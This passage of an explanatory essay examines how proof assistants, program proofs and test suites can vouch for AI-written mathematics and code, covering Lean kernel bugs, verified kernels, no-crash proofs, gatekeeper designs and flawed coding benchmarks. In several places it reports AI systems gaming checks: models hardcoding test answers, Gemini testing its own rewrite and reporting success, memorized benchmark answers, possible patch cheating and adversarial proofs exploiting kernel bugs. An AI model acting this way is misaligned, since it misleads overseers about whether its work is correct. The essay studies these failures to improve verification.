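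The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* explains that this bug did not affect Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in security to find more. Other proof assistants had bugs too. In 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq. De Moura said of the Collatz case that "This is going to keep happening" (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

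These were all deliberate searches or demonstrations. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether trained models will start doing so.

### Do more kernels help?

Lawrence Paulson (2026), one of the developers of the older proof assistant Isabelle, doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that a second kernel is worth much. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error the main kernel had missed, and compares the practice to towing a spare car in case the first one breaks down, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. Paulson thinks it is better to put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel handles complicated definitions directly, whereas Isabelle and some other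 systems construct them from a few simple axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction.

Paulson has a good case for smaller kernels, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of code that those systems keep outside the kernel. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Paulson acknowledges. The case against second kernels is weaker. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda would have caught every bug that Selsam found. None of those bugs had led to a false proof that anyone relied on, so Paulson's remark may still be literally true, but a second kernel is meant to catch such bugs. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would also have stopped the Collatz proof.

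How much a second kernel helps depends on who wrote the proof. Suppose that one kernel wrongly accepts a faulty proof with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept it is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 \, p_2$$

With a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, the chance for both is one in a million. This calculation is reasonable for honest mistakes, but not for an adversary, who can look for a bug in each kernel and then write one proof that exploits both, as Kumar's proof did. To get past a second kernel, the adversary has to find a second unrepaired bug, which takes less work if the kernels share code or design. Lean4lean, a kernel by Mario Carneiro that closely follows the official one, had the same fault with nested definitions.

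The more thorough solution is to prove that a kernel is sound. Carneiro's project has been working towards this for years, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported that the effort had already exposed one soundness bug. Breitner wanted a result sooner and supervised Claude as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof of its consistency. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory that makes all of them true. No interpretation makes "False" true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

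*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes three limits of the consistency proof. First, the proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Second, the official kernel checked the proof, which is slightly circular, though anyone can check it with other kernels. Third, the proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns the code into a working program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it occurred in both languages.

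Since October 2026, Lean has included both of these kernels, as well as nanoda and lean4lean, and one command checks a proof with all of them and the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche, among other tools, to check it.

### How much is left for people to inspect

Someone who spent ten seconds on each line of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would need about 36,000 hours, or 18 working years, and would probably miss things. Someone relying on the Lean check has to read a one-line statement and trust Mathlib's definitions of natural numbers and powers, which thousands of other proofs also use. The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder case, with 5,600 lines of definitions, but even at ten minutes a line, one person could read them in about 930 hours, or less than half a working year.

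The kernel is also small compared with the proofs it checks, and the work of examining it benefits every proof written in Lean. Statements are the more lasting problem because each new theorem needs its statement checked afresh. Developers can fix a kernel bug once for everybody, and con-leche rules out a whole class of these bugs, but no number of kernels would have helped with Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture. People who oversee AI-written mathematics would do well to spend most of their time on the statements.

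A Lean check doesn't give anyone an understanding of the proof. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has checked, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he describes this as basically an appeal to authority. That can be enough for someone who only needs to know whether a result is true. For example, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came with a Lean proof. Avigad and colleagues therefore see little doubt that the result is correct, even though they call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". However, they value formal proofs mainly as something to build on, and they expect Anthropic's 13 million lines to be of little use for that.

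Even running the check can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A full build on similar hardware takes almost six hours. De Moura says the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale to developments of this size, and at least one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines. Until that improves, most people will have to rely on someone else's report that the largest proofs passed.

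## Can proof give the same assurance for software and AI systems?

Programming languages have exact rules, so people can prove theorems about programs, and the kernel of a proof assistant can check the proofs just as it checks proofs about numbers. Theorems about programs are harder to use, though, because someone who relies on one also needs the program on their own computer to behave like the one in the theorem. For an AI system that acts in the world, they would also need a mathematical description of the part of the world it acts in.

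### Proving that a program sorts a list

Proving a program correct means proving that its output meets the specification for every permitted input. For example, a program f might sort a list of numbers by inserting each number in turn into its place among those already sorted.

The obvious specification is "the output is in order". But a function that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Adding "the output must contain the same items as the input" rules that function out, though the wording still needs care. If the input is 3, 1, 3, then the output 1, 3 is in order, and every number in either list is also in the other. The specification therefore has to count how often each number occurs:

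$$\forall L:\quad f(L) \text{ is in order} \;\wedge\; \forall x,\ \mathrm{count}(x, f(L)) = \mathrm{count}(x, L)$$

Nagashima (2026), in *ProofStudio*, which presents a website for trying out five proof assistants, uses these two conditions for the same sorting program.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The program returns an empty list unchanged, which is correct. Now suppose that it sorts every list of n numbers correctly. Given n + 1 numbers, it first sorts n of them, then inserts the last one after everything smaller and before everything else. The result is still in order, and the count of the inserted number has gone up by exactly one. So the program also sorts lists of n + 1 numbers, and therefore lists of every length.

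Only one list of numbers meets both conditions for a given input, so a program that meets the specification cannot return a wrong answer. It can still be too slow to use. A program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one is also correct, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

A slow program can be useful as a specification, because it is often short enough to understand at a glance. In an example from the talk *Lean* (2026), de Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree-shaped data structure. An AI system then wrote a version that avoids deeply nested function calls and proved that the two always give the same result. The new code and its proof came to about 70 lines, but anyone who understands the original three knows what the new version computes.

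### lean-zip and the code around it

The same talk describes a much larger case. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and proved properties of the new version, lean-zip. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so the theorems are about the program itself and not a separate description of it. One of the main ones is the round-trip theorem:

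$$\text{size}(d) < 2^{30} \text{ bytes} \implies \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

Here d is any data and ℓ is any compression level. Compressing less than one gibibyte of data (about 1.07 billion bytes) and then decompressing the result gives back the original. The phrase "For every possible input" on De Moura's slide is slightly too strong, given the size limit.

The theorem would also still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that compression makes anything smaller. Nobody thinks lean-zip does this, because it has other theorems about parts of the compression format and it passed zlib's tests. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send a file that no correctly working compressor would produce. A stronger specification would therefore still be better. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает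 технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude has proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the lean-zip library. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't learn that the code had been proved correct and give up, then had the agent attack the remaining code. The agent ran the library about 106 million times on altered inputs and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory faults in the code that the proofs covered, but found two faults outside that code.

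One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

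The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. But it held the sum in 64 bits, where numbers wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a malicious archive claimed the largest possible size, the runtime calculated

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The Lean runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026, and no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it, because they all assumed the runtime was correct.

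*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs (2026)* counts CompCert, a C compiler, among the first major successes of software proof. When researchers tested CompCert heavily in 2011, they found bugs in the front end, which had no proof, but none in the optimisation steps that had one.

### Proofs that 239 entry points do not crash

Very little of the world's software is in Lean. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way to prove things about existing code, which the company developed with the startup Theorem. The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and look for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that passes the input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, set out how the team turned these into theorems:

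1. They compiled the library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors, with extra instructions that stop the program if it misuses memory.
2. A tool combined this program with formal models of RISC-V and Linux to generate a theorem. It states that for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
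4. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library. The tool then generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proved that.

Claude could have cheated at the last step by changing a program until it did almost nothing and so couldn't crash. To discourage this, the team penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited the changes.

The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. It uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, a size that random testing seldom reaches. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but people hardly need to review it.

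People who use these libraries need to know the proofs' conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists several: the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on RISC-V. Most people run these libraries on other processors, so their copies contain different machine code from what the theorem covers. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem covers the patched version, and users have the old one until they update.

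Lim and colleagues wrote a small library to show how the entry point further limits the theorem. The library opens some data, reads it in chunks and closes it. Before each read, it should compare the requested amount with the data *remaining*, but it mistakenly compares it with the *total*. If a program requests 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test reads only once, which is always safe, so the no-crash theorem is true even though the library is dangerous to any program that reads twice.

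Lim and colleagues propose entry points that allow every legal sequence of calls, so that one theorem covers every program that uses the library properly. They have published these entry points for 29 libraries but haven't proved the theorems, which are harder because the proof has to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and any state the library keeps between them. This still seems the right direction, because users of a library care about their own calls, not those in its fuzz test.

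### What a software proof takes on trust

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about program proofs but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Asking what a proof assumes helps clarify what the label means in a given case.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls the machine and keeps other programs apart). It has about 8,700 lines of C code and a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Building it took about two person-years and verifying it took about twenty. The original proof, from 2009, assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct.

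A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in it can make a correct program misbehave. Researchers later dealt with this for seL4 by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The no-crash proofs avoid the problem by starting from the machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a first proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family used in most PCs.

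Even proofs about machine code depend on a model of the processor and its memory. In an attack called RowHammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring ones. The usual models don't include this effect, so a program proved correct in the model can still fail on real hardware.

**The environment.** A program also depends on the operating system, other software and sometimes physical equipment. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by people who write machine-checked proofs, gives the example of a nuclear reactor's control program, whose safety depends on how the reactor heats and cools. People can include more of these dependencies in the theorem, but then they have a longer statement to review.

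What people have to check themselves is already long enough to be a problem. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is far less to read than the proofs themselves, but at ten minutes a line, reading it carefully would still take one person more than two years of full-time work. The processor model can be reused for other programs.

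Some people ask an AI system to describe an existing program in a proof language and then prove things about the description, but the description may not match the program. In an example from the essay on theorem proving, an early version of Gemini was asked to test a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark on which leading models' descriptions of real systems were almost always valid code but matched the systems' behaviour only about 46% of the time.

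Such descriptions are still good for finding bugs, because someone can confirm each bug in the real program. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that a workflow with almost no human labour proved over 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are the more useful result, since the number of theorems doesn't show how much of the code they cover.

**The specification.** A mistake here is particularly hard to catch, because the faulty program passes every check that anyone makes against the faulty specification. It is tempting to have a second AI system review the specification, but Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why that may help less than expected. Let b be the chance that the writer gets a given specification wrong and t the chance that the reviewer misses the error. Averaged over all tasks, the share of errors that get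 past both is

$$E[b\,t] = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b, t)$$

Suppose b and t both average 10%. If the two systems fail independently, 1% of specifications are wrong. If instead both systems are confused by the same fifth of the tasks, fail half the time on those, and never fail on the rest, the averages are still 10%, but 5% of specifications are wrong (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). Two models with similar training may well be confused by the same requests.

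This is one reason to keep people in charge of specifications. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, has the human check the question while the verifier checks the answer. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a similar division of work on part of another compression library. Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept authority over the specifications and models.

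### Extending proof to AI systems

The programs discussed so far are ordinary software, even where an AI system wrote them. A language model is much harder to prove things about. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can define "helpful" or "harmless" as exactly as "in order".

*beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* discusses Compact Proofs, a project that proved how well some tiny networks perform a toy task. The computation needed for the proofs grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each piece of text. With fully cubic growth, increasing the width from 32 to 16,384 would multiply the computation by about 134 million (512³). The post's author regards proofs about the learned part of an AI system as a "nonstarter".

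*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, sets out a plan that doesn't necessarily require anyone to understand those numbers. Its authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The plan has three components:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
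- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right

The guarantee can also be a limit on risk, such as "according to the world model, the probability of harm is below one in a million".

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank, and the safety specification is that the temperature T must never exceed 90 °C. The world model has one rule for each setting of the heater:

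$$T_{\text{next minute}} \le \begin{cases} T + 2 & \text{if the heater is on} \\ T & \text{if the heater is off} \end{cases}$$

Engineers put a small program between the AI system and the heater. Each minute the program reads the temperature, and if it is above 88 °C, the program keeps the heater off, whatever command the AI system sends. The proof is another induction. If the tank is at 88 °C or below, it can reach at most 90 °C in the next minute. If it is between 88 and 90 °C, the heater is off and the temperature can't rise. So a tank that starts at or below 90 °C never goes above that.

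The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the AI system, so it holds even if the system is careless or hostile. Dalrymple calls this kind of program a "gatekeeper". In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple, to develop the approach.

### Can anyone model the world closely enough?

The tank can still overheat if the heater's metal stays hot for a while after the power goes off, the thermometer sticks at 70 °C, or there is a fire next door. In each case the theorem remains true, but the world model is wrong.

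Andrew Dickson, a critic of the plan, argues that this is unavoidable. Dickson expects no one to obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, only guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Dickson compares the problem to bridge engineering. Engineers calculate the loads on a simplified bridge, add a safety margin, and then keep inspecting the real one, because rust and floods can affect it in ways they didn't calculate. A bridge is also simpler to model than the AI dangers that worry people most, such as a new virus or a campaign of persuasion. Predicting those would require a model of human bodies, minds and societies.

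The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* attributes the problem to gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Proof closes the gap between the specification and the implementation. Dickson's objection is mainly about the gap between the implementation and reality.

Supporters reply that computer science has met such scepticism before, and they think it set the field back by decades. In a 1979 paper, three prominent computer scientists argued that program proofs would never earn the trust that mathematical proofs do, because they were too long and dull for anyone to read and discuss. But a machine can check a proof of any length, and AI systems can now write the proofs. Supporters have turned out to be right about the amount of work required. The seL4 proof took twenty person-years, while Claude dealt with 123 libraries in weeks, although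 "does not crash" is a much weaker property than "does exactly what the specification requires".

But making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer Dickson, who doubts the model rather than the proof. A better reply is that the model can be inaccurate as long as it errs on the side of caution. If the thermometer may be wrong by one degree, the engineers can lower the limit from 88 to 87 °C. If the tank might heat up by as much as 20 degrees a minute, they can lower it to about 70 °C. This works only while the system stays useful. If the reaction needs 80 °C, the engineers have to learn more about the heater before they can have both a working tank and a proof.

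A cautious model is probably possible for a tank, but nobody knows what one would look like for an AI system that talks to millions of people. A model that allowed for every way people might react to a message would rule out sending any. So Dickson seems right about AI systems with broad influence on people, while the supporters seem right about narrow systems whose physical effects engineers understand well.

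Digital systems suit proof best, because people designed chips and operating systems to follow exact rules. The large proofs of 2026 are all about digital systems, and they cover the software around AI systems more than the models themselves. That is useful for safety, since an AI system can escape from a container or break into a server only if the software lets it. The essay on theorem proving contains warnings, but its writers work on proofs for AI security themselves, and they expect much of the progress to come from better ways of finding out what people want and stating it formally.

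With a well-designed operating system, engineers could prove that an AI office assistant can't open the payroll folder or send email outside the company. They couldn't prove that it won't mislead a colleague in an email, because nobody has a formula for what makes an email misleading.

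## What does passing its tests show about a program?

Most software has no proof of correctness, so people rely on unit tests. A program f passes a suite of n tests if its output matches the expected one every time:

$$\text{pass} \iff f(x_1) = y_1 \;\wedge\; f(x_2) = y_2 \;\wedge\; \dots \;\wedge\; f(x_n) = y_n$$

A test suite checks whether a program gives the expected outputs for a set of chosen inputs. It covers only those inputs, whereas a proof that a program sorts correctly covers every list.

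Suppose a function that should remove duplicates from a list, keeping one copy of each number, has three tests: the list 1, 1, 2, a list containing only 5, and an empty list. A function that compares each number only with its neighbour passes all three, but fails on 1, 2, 1, where the two copies aren't side by side. Adding that list as a fourth test would catch this mistake. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so nobody can test them all.

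### How much 300 passes show

Testers can still learn something about the inputs they haven't tried if they pick the tests at random from real use. Let p be the share of real inputs on which the program fails. Each random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes is very unlikely. The values of p that leave at least a 5% chance of such a run satisfy

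$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After 300 straight passes, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most about 1% of real inputs. Tan's figure of 299 accepted outputs comes from the same calculation.

A limit of 1% is weak for a busy program. A payment system that handles a million transfers a day could meet it and still get 10,000 of them wrong. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, 300 random tests will miss it about 97% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests.

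The calculation also assumes that future inputs will resemble the sample, but attackers can choose inputs that don't. In the earlier bank example, the function charged the wrong fee on only one account out of 2⁶⁴, so its failure rate across all accounts was practically zero. But if the owner of that account made all their transfers from it, the function would charge the wrong fee on every one.

Programmers usually pick test cases where they expect trouble, such as an empty list, rather than at random. Twenty well-chosen tests may find more bugs than 300 random ones, but the 3/n formula applies only to random tests, so nobody can work out a failure rate by counting the chosen ones.

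### When the program's author has seen the tests

The formula also assumes that the author finished the program without knowing the tests. An author who has seen them can write a program that stores the n expected outputs and returns nonsense for every other input. This program passes every time, even if p is close to 100%. AI models sometimes cheat this way, but the formula can also fail when nobody cheats.

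Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 versions of a program without seeing the tests. Each version fails on 2% of real inputs, and their faults are unrelated. Any one version passes 300 random tests with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.23%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes is about 90%. A developer who keeps a version that passes all 300 tests and looks only at its test results will conclude that it fails on at most 1% of inputs, which is half the true rate.

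If the developer knows that there were k versions, a simple correction is

$$p \le \frac{\ln(20k)}{n}$$

For 1,000 versions and 300 tests, this gives about 3.3%. But the correction doesn't work if the developer trains a model against the tests, because earlier results then influence later attempts. The developer then needs tests that played no part in producing the program.

Keeping tests out of a model's training data is difficult when they are public. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for AI coding, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a bug report or feature request and the project's code as it was before anyone addressed it. The model's change passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others. The model can't see these tests while it works, but the projects are public, and AI developers often train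 on public code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that models had seen the answers. For each problem, GPT-5 spent 15 turns trying to get three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to output what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem. Google's model sometimes did so when given only the task's identifier.

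GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a recollection that the parameter was perhaps added around Django 4.1, so passing the tests was partly evidence of its memory of the project.

### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

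In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how well these tests predict which changes a project's maintainers would accept. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said whether they would *merge* each one, meaning accept it into the main version of the project. The main analysis covered 95 problems and five models.

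Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them where any change came from. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, and METR used this figure as the baseline. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests. METR also estimated the task length at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a person would need for the task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest Anthropic model in the study, that length was about 50 minutes based on the tests and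 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

Many of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't fix the reported problem. Passing the tests was therefore not reliable evidence even of correct behaviour. When Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fewer changes failed the tests, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose, because more changes failed on code quality alone.

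METR warns against reading this as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI-written changes.

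All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure of one half probably doesn't describe the models of late 2026. The reason for the gap probably still applies, because a test that only compares outputs can't detect wordy code.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail work that does what the description asks. In the same investigation, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3, one of its earlier models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or description.

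In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one problem, the task was to make a tool include Python's type annotations in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so a correct solution with a different function name failed immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One problem came from a change that had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the one described and failed.

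The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, which are the ones most likely to have faulty tests. These are about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. Even so, a model that can't pass those 82 legitimately can score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The remaining differences between models could easily depend on which ones had memorized more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for these reasons, and the research group Epoch AI's page on it, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

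METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected valid work. The apparent conflict with the earlier finding may come from how METR chose the changes, since it didn't pick them at random or concentrate on problems that models repeatedly failed. Faulty rejections can't explain METR's main result, which concerns changes that passed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged 249 of the tasks (34.1%) broken, while AI agents under human supervision judged 200 (27.4%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

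Some of these tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Since 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, or because it guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases from a proper solution.

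OpenAI gives a plausible reason why both benchmarks had the same problem. They take their tests from real projects, where programmers usually write them to confirm one particular change after a long discussion with colleagues. The tests suit that purpose, but nobody designed them to judge every possible solution by someone who missed the discussion.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

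Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, and *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) applies largely the same method to larger and more varied tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

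For every task, the maintainer also writes a list of grading criteria. Some are *blockers*, which cover anything that would stop the maintainer from merging the change. The others cover lesser matters such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted share of the points. The grading combines several methods:

| What the grader checks | How it checks |
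| --- | --- |
| Whether the change solves the problem | Runs tests that the agent hasn't seen |
| The same, where solutions may take many forms | A language model adapts the tests to the solution, then the grader runs them |
| Whether the project still builds and follows its formatting rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| Whether the agent's own tests are any good | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
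| Whether the change leaves unrelated code alone | Limits which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
| Whether the code suits the project | A language model reviews it against written instructions |

The fourth method checks an agent's new test by running it on the code that still contains the bug. If the test passes, it can't detect that bug.

The maintainers also test their own criteria. Each writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution that might pass, to expose false acceptances, and a correct but unusual one that might fail, to expose false rejections. Lu and colleagues report that the rate of false acceptances is 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition doesn't plan to publish the tasks, which should help keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes an intermediate version, adds that an agent scores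 zero if it uses the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution.

One task shows how working code can fail. The agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning a program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream, where programs write their error messages.

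`LOG_WARNING` now writes to the same stream, so the user sees the correct message. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker. No number of tests of the program's output could have caught the fault, because the two versions currently behave the same.

FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a task may describe a bug in one part of the code that also exists in a similar part. A thorough agent fixes both without being asked. Many benchmarks can't measure this because their instructions spell out everything the tests will check.

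When Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. On version 1.1 they had scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6%, so the new tasks separate the models much more clearly.

The share of Opus 5.5's changes that clear every blocker is at least 45.5%, and may be considerably higher, because a change that clears them all can still lose points on lesser criteria. The 45.5% score is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

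### Is this still a mechanical check?

The hidden tests, the build commands and the limits on files all work by fixed rules. A language model can also review whether code suits the project without anyone present, but its verdict doesn't follow a fixed rule, and the same code might get a different verdict on another day.

The adapted tests fall somewhere in between. A language model rewrites them so that they don't fail a good solution over a function's name, which was the problem with `get_annotation`. They then run by fixed rules like any other tests. But a careless rewrite could remove the comparison that would have exposed a bug, so the results are reliable only if the model adapted the tests well.

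Much of the human judgement goes into the 40 hours of preparation. The maintainer decides in advance what would make a change unacceptable, and the grader then applies those decisions to any number of attempts. The preparation is worth the effort for a benchmark that tests many models several times each, but makes little sense for a single change to a real project, which the maintainer could just read.

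The preparation also showed that a maintainer's approval isn't a perfect standard. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition found that closer review often exposed subtle cases the original had missed. In one project, an AI agent checking the tasks found a security hole in the existing code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

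Once someone knows about such a hole, they can write a test that sends the malicious input and confirms that the program now rejects it. They can also write automated checks for a project's conventions, if those are simple enough to state as rules. A machine can then check for problems that people used to have to look for, but somebody has to notice each problem first.

Maintainability is harder to test because it depends on changes that nobody has made yet. A maintainer can foresee that someone may want to send warnings to a file, but can't write a test for every future change. When an AI-written change passes a good test suite, reviewers can reasonably trust its behaviour in the cases the tests cover. They should spend their time on untested cases and on whether the next programmer will be able to change the code safely.

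## Why is there no general checker for version control and system administration?

Reviewers usually have time to read an AI-written code change before someone merges it. *Operational tasks*, which change a live system, often leave no time for review. When an agent deletes a database or rewrites a team's shared history, the change takes effect at once.

As with the earlier request to clean up old branches, a program can confirm what changed but not whether anyone wanted the change. For example, the same Git force-push command can be harmless one day and destroy a colleague's work the next.

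### How a force-push works

Git stores a project's history as a chain of *commits*. Each commit records the project's files at one moment and links to the commit before it. A branch is only a name that points to its latest commit, and the links lead back from there through the branch's whole history.

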